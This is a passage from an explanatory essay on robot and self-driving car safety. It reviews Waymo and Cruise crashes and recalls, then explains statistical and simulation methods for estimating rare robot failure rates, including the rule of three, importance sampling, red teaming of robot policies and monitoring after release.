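A milder version of this happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when robotaxis run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, stopped in traffic during power outages and caused gridlock, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026). Stopping can be a reasonable fallback for one car that can't handle a situation, but when many cars stop at once, they block the streets.

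That recall concerned another shared fault. On faster roads, the cars slowed down for standing water but might still drive into it. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that the US road-safety regulator estimated that all 3,791 recalled vehicles had the defect. Only cars that met a flood would fail, but a storm puts many cars in that situation at once.

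Sharing software also makes failures faster to fix than they are in human drivers, who can't all be retrained in a day. Waymo restricted where its cars could drive in bad weather on the same day that one of them entered a flooded road, and the whole fleet received the change.

### The Cruise collision

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a woman in San Francisco stepped into a crosswalk against a red light and paused in the road. A human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi also hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), according to a law firm's investigation released by Cruise (2024). She survived with severe injuries.

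Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* summarises the engineering firm Exponent's findings on why the taxi moved after the impact. The woman had fallen out of view of the car's lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The car ran over her with its left wheel and stopped, but its software had misclassified the frontal impact as a side collision. The car therefore tried to pull over to the curb instead of staying where it was, and moved forward at 7.7 miles per hour with the woman underneath. The software had also miscalculated the car's position and did not detect that it was already in the lane beside the curb.

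The manoeuvre was a safety measure. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) explains that the car was moving out of traffic to reach a "minimal risk condition". Pedestrians often cross against the light, and cars often pull over after a collision, but the combination was unusual, and it made the precaution cause further harm. Moving a power strip would likewise cause harm if its cord were looped around a plant pot.

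Experts disagree about the first impact. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), Exponent found that the taxi had correctly detected and tracked both the woman and the Nissan, and hit her because the Nissan had thrown her into its path. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that the taxi had several possible ways to avoid hitting her, but that its software could not recognise that a car in the next lane was about to hit a pedestrian.

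The same paper notes that the software failed to detect the dragging even though one camera could partly see the woman's legs. As a simple safeguard, it suggests having the car wait for a remote worker's confirmation before moving after a crash with a pedestrian. The software would still have to recognise that a pedestrian was involved, but it would not have to work out where she was.

Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and stated that a car with the updated software would have stayed still, according to *ODI Resume* (2025), the report that closed the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's investigation. As with many unfamiliar failures, the fix was fairly simple but came only after someone had been hurt.

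Cruise called the collision its first pedestrian injury in over five million miles. NHTSA later counted three injury collisions with pedestrians in the company's data, perhaps over a different period. Either way, such injuries were rare, and the law firm's report describes this one as the most severe accident in Cruise's history. California suspended the company's driverless permit three weeks after the collision, partly because regulators said Cruise had not told them about the dragging. Some of the harm to Cruise therefore came from how its managers handled the accident.

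Neither Cruise's nor Waymo's cars relied on imitation alone. Cruise's pull-over came from a collision-detection subsystem, and Waymo also uses maps, driving restrictions and remote staff. Their records show what kinds of failure can remain after a lot of engineering, but they don't measure how often a robot trained only on demonstrations would fail.

### What Waymo's crashes add up to

Waymo has a much longer record, with 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver up to June 2026. It compares its cars' crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. The last column of the table is an estimate from the published percentages.

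| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | Waymo crashes, approximate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 183 |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 80 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 3 |

Many of the reported crashes are trivial. Of those that did not involve pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, 41% changed the vehicles' speed by less than 1 mile per hour.

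About 180 of the 183 crashes with injuries caused only minor or moderate ones. The three serious crashes did most of the harm only if each was, on average, more than 60 times as bad as one of the others. Many people would consider a death that much worse, but fewer would say the same of a badly broken leg, and the serious category includes both.

The count is also too small to rely on. If serious crashes happen at random at a steady rate, a count of three is compatible with a long-run average of about 0.6 to 8.8 crashes over the same distance. The break-even factor could then be as low as 20 or as high as 300. Waymo doesn't yet publish a separate rate for deaths because its cars haven't driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. It takes the severity of these injuries from police reports, and leaves a crash unclassified if it can't get the report in time.

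Even if the serious crashes did most of the harm, they may not have come from unfamiliar situations. About 88 of the crashes with injuries, nearly half, were front-to-rear collisions between vehicles. Another 15 were between vehicles at intersections, and seven involved pedestrians. These are ordinary kinds of road accident, although some may have had unusual causes that the categories don't capture. If a car brakes suddenly for something it doesn't recognise and the driver behind hits the car, the crash is recorded as front-to-rear.

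The newsletter Understanding AI reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes from an earlier period, when the company had driven 96 million miles. The crash that was arguably most clearly Waymo's fault happened because a front wheel came off. Any car could have this mechanical failure, and more driving demonstrations would not have prevented it.

Serious crashes fell by more than injury crashes as a whole, the opposite of what one would expect if Waymo had only removed everyday failures. This may be partly because human drivers cause many of their worst crashes in familiar ways, such as speeding, drinking or looking at a phone. A machine can avoid all of these without handling strange situations any better. The difference between the two reductions may also be smaller than it appears, given the uncertainty about the three serious crashes.

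The data come from the company itself, but they are based on crash reports it must file with the regulator, and its methods have been peer-reviewed. Critics want more independent evaluation (Quartz, 2026).

Two severe accidents soon after the period covered by the data resembled the start of the Cruise collision. In Los Angeles in July 2026, a car hit a pedestrian who was pushing a cart, then swerved across the road into a Waymo, according to Waymo's account in ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026). In Dallas in August, a car hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died, according to the police account in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026).

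Another car started each of these accidents, so neither is clear evidence of a failure by Waymo's software. But they suggest that a larger fleet will repeatedly encounter situations that seemed like freak events when the fleet was small. The totals are also sensitive to single accidents, since one more serious crash would lower the break-even factor from 60 to 45.

### Failures that led to recalls

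Recalls show more about unfamiliar situations than crash totals do, because they describe what the software got wrong. The flooding recall followed an accident in San Antonio on April 20, 2026, when an empty Waymo drove onto a flooded road and the water swept it into a creek. Workers recovered the car four days later, according to WSOC-TV's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026). Another empty Waymo had to be rescued from high water in the same city on April 4.

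Nobody was hurt in these two accidents, so they add nothing to the injury statistics. But the vehicles were empty, and the same mistake could have drowned passengers. Because the harm depended largely on whether anyone was on board, two harmless cases are a poor guide to the average harm of driving into a flood.

Waymo then recalled 3,871 cars because they could enter closed construction zones on freeways. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) reports at least 13 such incidents. The company had already taken its cars off freeways while it worked on a fix, but the problem came back, with another 11 incidents involving closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 9, 2026, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026). California then barred the cars from its freeways. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving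 cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that, according to Waymo, none of the incidents behind this second freeway recall caused a collision or injury.

A separate recall did follow a collision, in May 2026. A Waymo stopped when a police officer directing traffic by hand signaled it to. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car rolled forward into another vehicle. Cruise's software had likewise lost track of a person who was no longer in view. Both cars handled the first part of the situation correctly or at least plausibly, so a test that ended there would have missed the failure.

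Waymo's cars have repeatedly passed school buses that were stopped for children. The school district in Austin, Texas, listed 19 violations in November 2025, at least five of them after Waymo said it had fixed the software, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. A year later, the regulator was investigating whether the fix had worked. School buses are a familiar sight, and these failures are frequent enough to count as common, but a single one could kill a child.

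Asking a person for help didn't solve the problem either. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes how, in January 2026, a Waymo stopped for a school bus and asked a remote worker whether the bus had its signals on. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

The same month, a Waymo hit a child who had run into the road from between vehicles near a school in Santa Monica, which is a common danger. The car braked from 17 to below 6 miles per hour before the impact, according to Waymo, and she had only minor injuries. In this small set of cases, the unusual situations mostly led to alarming incidents without injuries, while a common one led to an injury. This is some evidence against the view that unfamiliar failures do most of the harm, but a single flooded car with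 someone inside could have reversed the result.

### Humanoids, and robots that can do little harm

Humanoids have no comparable record. Mint mentions two mishaps that spread widely online in 2026. In one, a humanoid danced uncontrollably in a restaurant, and in the other, a humanoid kicked a small child during a performance in China.

The manufacturers' statement that they know of no serious injuries or deaths is mildly reassuring at best. They benefit from reporting none, and nobody can calculate an injury rate without knowing how many hours the robots have worked near people. Some robots are also kept away from people. Those that Agility has placed in a car-parts factory, for example, work inside a Plexiglas cage. A good record there would show that the cage works, but would be little evidence that the same robot is safe in a kitchen.

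*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mentions a Unitree H1 that lost control during testing in July 2025 and damaged equipment. It also cites a lawsuit in which a former safety engineer at Figure AI alleges that the company's humanoids could strike with more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. The allegation isn't a finding, but the lack of serious injuries so far can't show how badly a humanoid could injure someone.

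For many other robots, common failures may well cause most of the harm. A person can pinch a finger in a joint, trip over a base that has stopped in a corridor, or get hit after stepping inside a fence to clear a jam. Engineers can foresee all of these and address them with guards, training and better prevention skills. The case of the child at the performance may belong in this group too, since standing close to a robot that is swinging its legs is obviously dangerous.

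When a robot can't do much damage, its common minor failures can cause more harm than its rare severe ones. Suppose a slow, light robot bruises someone in 1 task out of 10,000, at a cost of $50, and the worst it can do is break a finger, at a cost of $5,000. A broken finger is 100 times as bad as a bruise, so broken fingers cause more total harm only if they happen more than once in a million tasks. Any single kind of failure rarer than that causes less harm than the bruises, no matter how unfamiliar its cause is.

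Brad Porter, who runs the robot company Cobot, makes a similar argument to Mint. His wheeled robots move at walking speed, don't have a crushing grip and, he says, don't need to put much energy into their surroundings. A 30 kg robot at walking speed has about 30 joules of kinetic energy, compared with the roughly 700 joules released when a 90 kg humanoid falls over. But Cobot's robots also push carts, and a 200 kg cart at the same speed has about 200 joules, so the load has to count as part of the robot.

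Researchers could use official injury records to test this view, but they would also need to know what caused each injury, how many hours the robots worked and whether the robots followed a learned policy. Traditional industrial robots repeat fixed movements, so the injuries they cause are weak evidence about robots that choose their movements from camera images. Replacing a person with a robot can also prevent harm, which the robot's injury record would not show. Noble Machines, which is developing a humanoid for construction sites and mines, argues that keeping people away from toxic chemicals and heavy machinery is the greatest safety feature.

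However, low speed and low weight limit only the harm a robot does with its own body. A household arm too weak to bruise anyone could still turn the wrong knob and burn the house down, so rare failures could account for most of the harm it does.

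## What testing can show about rare failures

Developers of a household robot arm need to know before they sell it whether it starts a fire once in a million tasks or once in 100 million. Measuring this by running the arm repeatedly and counting the fires would take millions of trials. Several methods need far fewer, but they cover only situations that someone has described in advance, so they are weakest for failures nobody expects.

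### How much a run of successes proves

Suppose a robot completes n tasks without a failure. If its true failure rate is p per task and the tasks are independent, the chance of such a run is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the run, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n

If a robot completes n independent trials without a failure, 3/n is a 95% upper bound on its failure rate. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, fewer than 1 in 20 sets of n trials would end without a failure.

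Laboratory evaluations usually have tens of trials. For example, *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) ran each policy 30 times under ordinary conditions and at least 20 times under each changed condition. A policy that succeeded in all 30 trials could still fail in 1 task out of 10.

| Failure rate to rule out | Tasks needed without a failure | Robot-days at 100 tasks a day |
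|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 30 | 0.3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 30 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 30,000 |

A team with 100 robots would need 300 days for the last row. If one failure occurred during the test, the team would need about 4.7 million tasks in total, or 474 days. Robots that are safe enough also often fail this test. A robot that starts a fire once in 3 million tasks is three times as safe as required, but it has only a 37% chance of completing 3 million tasks without starting one.

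The test is also dangerous. If the robot starts one fire in a million tasks, 3 million tasks will cause three fires on average. Developers could run the test in a fireproof laboratory, but the rule of three would apply only if the laboratory tasks were a fair sample of the tasks in real use.

### How far a self-driving car would have to drive

In the classic calculation of this kind, Kalra and Paddock (2016) worked out how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Their report for the research organisation RAND, *Driving to Safety*, compared the cars with human drivers in the United States, who had 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles in 2013. The times in the table assume 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

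| What the test should establish, with 95% confidence | For deaths | For reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if none occur in the test | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million miles (2 months) |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 125 million miles (5.7 years) |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion miles (500 years) | 161 million miles (7.3 years) |

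The first row comes from the rule of three again, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million. The figure in the second row is much larger because testers would need to record about 96 deaths to measure the rate to within 20%. The third row allows a one in five chance that the test misses a real improvement.

In *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), Kalra calculates that a larger fleet of 10,000 cars could drive the 275 million miles in six weeks, but that would put thousands of unproven cars on public roads. She concludes that widespread deployment will be the true test.

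Waymo's cars have covered 271.3 million driverless miles, almost exactly the distance in the first row. However, the calculation assumes that there are no deaths over that distance and that the cars stay the same throughout.

### Why updates weaken old evidence

Developers keep updating the software in robots and self-driving cars. Strictly speaking, a trial is evidence only about the version tested.

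Suppose the team with 100 robots releases a new policy every month. Each version starts with no record and does 300,000 tasks, enough to rule out a failure rate above 1 in 100,000 if none of them fails. After ten months and 3 million tasks without a failure, the team can say that the average failure rate across the ten versions is probably below one in a million. But the latest version could be much worse than that average. If it fails once in 100,000 tasks, it still has a 5% chance of getting through its month without a failure.

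How much of the old evidence still applies depends on the update. If engineers add a lower speed limit outside the policy, most of the robot's behaviour probably stays the same. If they retrain the whole policy on new demonstrations, any movement could change, including precautions unrelated to the new data. Even a separate addition can cause new failures, as when the stirring robot's skill for preventing sliding began to overturn the bowl. Engineers can rerun their old tests after each update, but this only checks for failures they already know about. Kalra and Paddock note that as cars improve, confirming each change in their performance will take many millions of miles of driving.

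### Making hazards frequent on purpose

Ordinary testing is slow because most tasks contain no hazard. *Importance sampling* makes hazards common in a simulation, then gives each failure less weight to make up for it:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) Σ fᵢ · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here n is the number of simulated runs, and fᵢ is 1 if run i fails and 0 if it doesn't. The situation in run i, xᵢ, has probability p(xᵢ) in real use and q(xᵢ) in the simulation.

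Suppose someone's hand appears beside the pot in 1 task out of 10,000, the robot touches the hand in 20% of those tasks, and it never fails otherwise. Its true failure rate is therefore 1 in 50,000. Developers run 1,000 simulated tasks and make the hand appear in half of them, so the robot touches the hand about 100 times. Each failure has a weight of 1/10,000 divided by 1/2, which is 1/5,000. The weights add up to about 0.02, and dividing by 1,000 runs gives about 0.00002, or 1 in 50,000.

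This estimate has a margin of error of about 19%. Ordinary testing would need more than 5 million tasks to be as precise.

Developers can use the same idea with a real robot by staging the hazard. If the robot completes 300 staged trials without touching the hand, it probably touches hands in no more than 1% of the tasks where they appear. Hands appear in 1 task out of 10,000, so this hazard would then cause at most one failure in a million tasks. This estimate holds only if the staged hands move like real ones. One robot could finish the trials in three days.

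The developers must know how often the hazard really occurs. If they assume that hands appear in 1 task out of 10,000 but the real rate is 1 in 1,000, the estimate is ten times too low, and more simulated runs won't correct it.

Importance sampling can also miss failures in situations the developers considered safe. Suppose the robot also drops the pot in 1 ordinary task out of 100,000, so its total failure rate is 3 in 100,000. The 500 simulated tasks without a hand have only a 0.5% chance of including a drop, so the test will nearly always give about 2 in 100,000, with the same small margin of error. If a drop does occur, it has a weight of about 2 and raises the estimate to about 1 in 500. These rare high estimates make the method correct on average over many tests, even though almost every individual estimate is too low.

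### Accelerated driving tests

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) used reweighted tests of this kind for self-driving cars in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. They trained simulated drivers to create dangerous situations around the car under test. This training is difficult because so little of normal driving is dangerous. They therefore removed the uneventful stretches from the training data and kept the critical moments. Mcity, the University of Michigan's vehicle-testing centre, gives the example of another driver running a red light.

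Researchers tested a real automated car on highway and urban test tracks, using augmented reality to add simulated vehicles around it. Their method made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. The same speed-up would reduce the 275 million miles in RAND's calculation to between 2,750 and 275,000 miles, although the speed-up for deaths could well be different.

Feng and colleagues report that the faster tests remain unbiased, meaning that on average they give the right crash rate for the simulated traffic. The researchers modelled that traffic on recordings of ordinary driving. If the model doesn't include a pedestrian thrown into the car's path by another vehicle, as in the Cruise collision, the estimate leaves out such crashes no matter how many tests the researchers run.

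Developers of household robots would need similar data about homes, such as how often children reach for pans and how often people leave towels on burners. They can't get this data from a collection of successful demonstrations.

### Searching for the boundary between success and failure

Sometimes developers know what might cause a failure, such as a heavy or slippery object, but not how heavy or slippery is too much. They can start with tests spread evenly across the possibilities, then add tests where the results were mixed. Kim (2026) does this in *ROBOGATE* for simulated robots that pick up an object and put it down elsewhere.

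The tests vary eight properties, including the object's weight, size and friction and the number of obstacles. Kim first ran 10,000 evenly spread tests on each of two robot arms, a Franka Panda and a UR5e. Kim then ran another 10,000 tests on the Franka in the ranges where it had succeeded 30% to 70% of the time. A simple statistical model used the results to predict which tests would fail.

The *AUC* measures how well the risk scores predict failure. It is the chance that a randomly chosen failed test gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing would give 0.5. The AUC rose from 0.754 with only the first stage to 0.780 with both, a small gain for twice as many Franka tests.

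Even this gain is doubtful. Kim doesn't describe separate tests for checking the predictions, so the model may have been graded on its own training data. Kim reports the same AUC, 0.754, for a model trained on the first stage and one trained on 20,000 evenly spread tests. The figure for a third approach, which puts every test near the boundary from the start, is only an estimate. In the second stage, 31% of tests fell in the mixed zone, less than the roughly 40% Kim expected from even sampling within the same ranges.

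The search produces a simple formula for how much friction the robot needs to pick up an object of a given weight half the time. For a 1 kg object, the formula gives 0.82, but the paper's worked example gives 0.62. Anyone who wanted to use the formula to set a safety limit would first have to resolve this discrepancy.

A bigger problem for rare failures is that the search looks for places where the robot fails about half the time. The Franka arm failed 67% of the evenly spread tests, so failures were easy to find. For a robot that fails once in a million tasks, the first stage would probably find no failures, leaving nothing to guide the second stage. The arm also followed a fixed script, so the experiment shows little about how learned policies fail.

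Kim tested seven learned models on a separate set of 68 simulated scenarios, and all of them failed every time. One was a version of NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 that had succeeded 97.65% of the time on tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, which runs in a different simulator, MuJoCo. Kim concludes that a good benchmark score is poor evidence that a robot is ready for use. That may be right, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of changing simulators, because the new scenarios also had different objects, layouts and cameras. An error in connecting the models to the simulator could also have caused the failures, and Kim suspects that one of the seven had a mismatch in the scale of its movements.

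### Predicting failures from edited photographs

*Red teaming* means deliberately looking for ways to make a system fail. Majumdar and colleagues try to do this without running the robot in the new conditions. Their method, RoboART, has four steps:

1. Take photographs from the start of ordinary tasks, and use an image generator to change one thing, such as the lighting or the height of the table.
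2. Feed the edited photographs to the policy and measure how far its internal representation of each one is from those of its training images.
3. Set a threshold so that the share of ordinary photographs above it matches the policy's ordinary failure rate. If the policy fails 35% of the time, 35% of ordinary photographs should be above the threshold.
4. Use the share of edited photographs above the threshold as the predicted failure rate in the new condition.

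The researchers tested this on two policies that had learned to grasp objects from more than 3,000 demonstrations. They predicted the effects of 12 changes, then checked the predictions with over 500 trials on a real robot. Some effects were hard to guess. Changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut one policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing close to the table made almost no difference.

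RoboART ranked the changes fairly well. The rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for no relationship, was 0.8 for the first policy and 0.7 for the second. The predicted success rates were off by an average of 10 percentage points for the first policy and 19 for the second. With only about 20 real trials per change, chance alone would produce an average error of up to about 9 points. Chance could therefore explain most of the error for the first policy but only about half for the second.

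The predictions also helped the researchers decide what to record next. They collected about 100 new demonstrations for each of the three changes under which the policy was predicted to do worst, and the policy then succeeded two to seven times as often under those changes. It also succeeded more often under lighting and background colours that the new demonstrations didn't include.

RoboART is therefore useful for finding large weaknesses with little effort. But it is far too coarse for rare failures, because with 100 edited photographs per change, the lowest failure rate above zero that it can predict is 1%. It also can't detect a danger that doesn't appear in the first photograph. Majumdar and colleagues give the example of an object that is heavier than it looks. Another example would be a power strip with its cord hidden behind a plant pot.

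### Testing a robot inside a generated video

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) use a world model to generate video of what a robot would do from a given starting scene. They made the model by training Veo, Google DeepMind's video generator, further on robot recordings. The policy receives the first images from four cameras and chooses the robot's movements. The model then generates the images that should follow, and the policy responds to those. People watch the resulting eight-second videos and judge whether the robot succeeded.

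The researchers compared the videos with more than 1,600 trials on real two-armed robots, using eight versions of a policy and five tasks. In familiar scenes, the simulator ranked the versions accurately. It also predicted lower success rates than the real robots achieved, so its rankings are more trustworthy than its rates.

They then tested the best version under four changes: a new background, a small soft toy in the scene, a large soft toy, and an unfamiliar object to pick up. The simulator correctly predicted that the unfamiliar object would cause the most trouble and the toys the least. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, but with only four data points, a correlation at least this high would occur by chance about 7% of the time. When the simulator ranked two changes in the wrong order, the real difference between them was small. The average ranking error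 was 6 percentage points on the researchers' measure.

The videos can also show why a policy fails. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the robot reached for a more familiar banana.

The researchers generated scenes containing a hazard and used a language model to select those where safety depended on the robot's movements. In one video, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly, and its gripper touched a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop that had scissors lying on it. When the researchers recreated these scenes with props, the real robot made the same mistakes. This is a promising way to find dangerous behaviour without endangering anyone, but we can't tell from these selected examples what share of the predicted dangers were real or what share of real dangers the simulator missed.

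The generator sometimes makes objects appear from nowhere, and it has difficulty with contact between the gripper and small objects. Eight seconds is also too short to show many household accidents, such as a fire that starts when a robot lights a burner hours after hanging a towel over it.

### Correcting a simulator with real trials

Developers can correct for a simulator's errors by testing some scenes both in simulation and on a real robot:

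estimated failure rate = simulated failure rate + average of (real result − simulated result)

A result is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The average is over the scenes tested both ways, which should be a random sample of all the simulated scenes.

Suppose a simulated robot fails in 40% of 10,000 scenes. Developers test a real robot in 100 of those scenes, and it fails in 32, while the simulated robot failed in 42. The simulated failure rate is 10 percentage points too high in those 100 scenes, so the corrected estimate for the real robot across all 10,000 is 30%.

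The benefit depends on how often the simulated and real results for the same scene agree. If they disagree in 12 of the 100 scenes, the corrected estimate has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, compared with 9 for the real trials alone. The simulation then improves precision as much as about 90 extra real trials would. If the results agreed no more often than chance, the simulation would not improve the estimate and could make it less precise.

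This works well for common failures, but for rare ones the rule of three applies again. Even if the simulator and the real robot agree in all 100 scenes, the simulator could be missing failures that happen in 3% of tasks. To show that it misses failures in fewer than one in a million tasks, developers would need 3 million real trials, which they were trying to avoid. They can reduce that number by using their real trials on staged hazards and reweighting the results, but only for hazards they know how to stage.

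### Situations missing from the description

Tests that need fewer trials rely on a description of what might happen. Kim's description lists eight properties, and Majumdar and colleagues' lists 12 changes. Importance sampling needs a list of situations with their probabilities. A language model can suggest hazards that engineers wouldn't have thought of, but the test still covers only what is in the description.

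The choice of test situations can greatly change a robot's measured success rate. A scripted controller on a Franka arm succeeded in 33% of Kim's evenly spread tests, which included many heavy and slippery objects. On the 68 scenarios where the learned models failed, a scripted controller on the same kind of arm succeeded every time. Neither figure is the arm's success rate in a factory, which depends on the objects handled there.

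Situations left out of the description don't affect the result, which makes them harder to notice. In the imaginary kitchen, each of the 1,000 hazards occurs in 1 task out of 100,000, so 1 task in 100 is hazardous. Suppose developers stage each hazard 30 times and the robot never fails. After 30,000 successful trials, it probably fails in no more than 1 out of 10,000 hazardous tasks, or 1 out of a million tasks overall.

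Now suppose the list left out another 100 hazards that are just as common, and the robot fails in 10% of them. These would cause a failure in 1 task out of 10,000, 100 times the limit the developers thought they had established. More staged trials of the listed hazards would only make the developers more confident in the wrong figure. They could use a Good–Turing estimate to detect that the list is incomplete, but only if they have recordings from ordinary homes.

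Ordinary trials in real homes don't have this problem, because they include unlisted hazards as often as those hazards really occur. If cords loop around plant pots in 1 home out of 1,000, a large enough sample of homes will include some. Such trials take so long for the same reason. Developers probably can't test against a complete list of hazards instead, since Sinha, Dixit and colleagues consider such a list infeasible.

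### Monitoring after release

Once robots are on sale, they supply these ordinary trials in large numbers. A fleet of 10,000 robots that each do 100 tasks a day completes 3 million tasks in three days. Monitoring can therefore reveal hazards nobody listed and measure how often the listed ones occur, which makes later simulations more accurate. But customers are the first to encounter a new hazard, and many of them don't know they are taking part in a test.

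Monitoring has to record how much the robots are used as well as what goes wrong. Since 2021, US regulators have required companies to report crashes involving self-driving cars, but not the miles the cars drive, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. IIHS notes in a related study that Waymo publishes its mileage, while other companies release very limited figures or none. Without the mileage, outsiders can't tell whether a company has few crashes because its cars are safe or because it has hardly any on the road.

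The monitoring must also suit the failure. Kim proposes watching a robot's last 100 tasks and raising a warning if its success rate falls by 5%. This could detect a worn gripper or a change in the objects the robot handles. It would not detect a rise from one fire in 10 million tasks to one in a million, because 100 tasks would almost certainly include no fires at either rate. To detect that change, a company would have to combine reports from the whole fleet over several days or weeks.

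Near misses can give an earlier warning because they are more frequent than accidents. If robots record every emergency stop and every pan that nearly slides off a stove, the company may find a problem before anyone gets hurt. However, a robot that doesn't recognise a danger won't record it as a near miss, so the company also needs reports from owners.

Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies before widespread use, and regulations that are revised as evidence comes in. A company could use the rule of three to decide how quickly to expand from a pilot. After n tasks without a fire, the fire rate is probably no higher than 3/n, so the next n tasks should cause at most three fires on average. The company stays within this limit if it no more than doubles its total number of tasks at each stage. If it went straight from 10,000 fire-free test tasks to a million tasks a day, its evidence would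 be compatible with 300 fires on the first day.

After any major update to the policy, the earlier record is weaker evidence about how the robots will perform, so the company would have to release the new version to a small part of the fleet and expand again from there.
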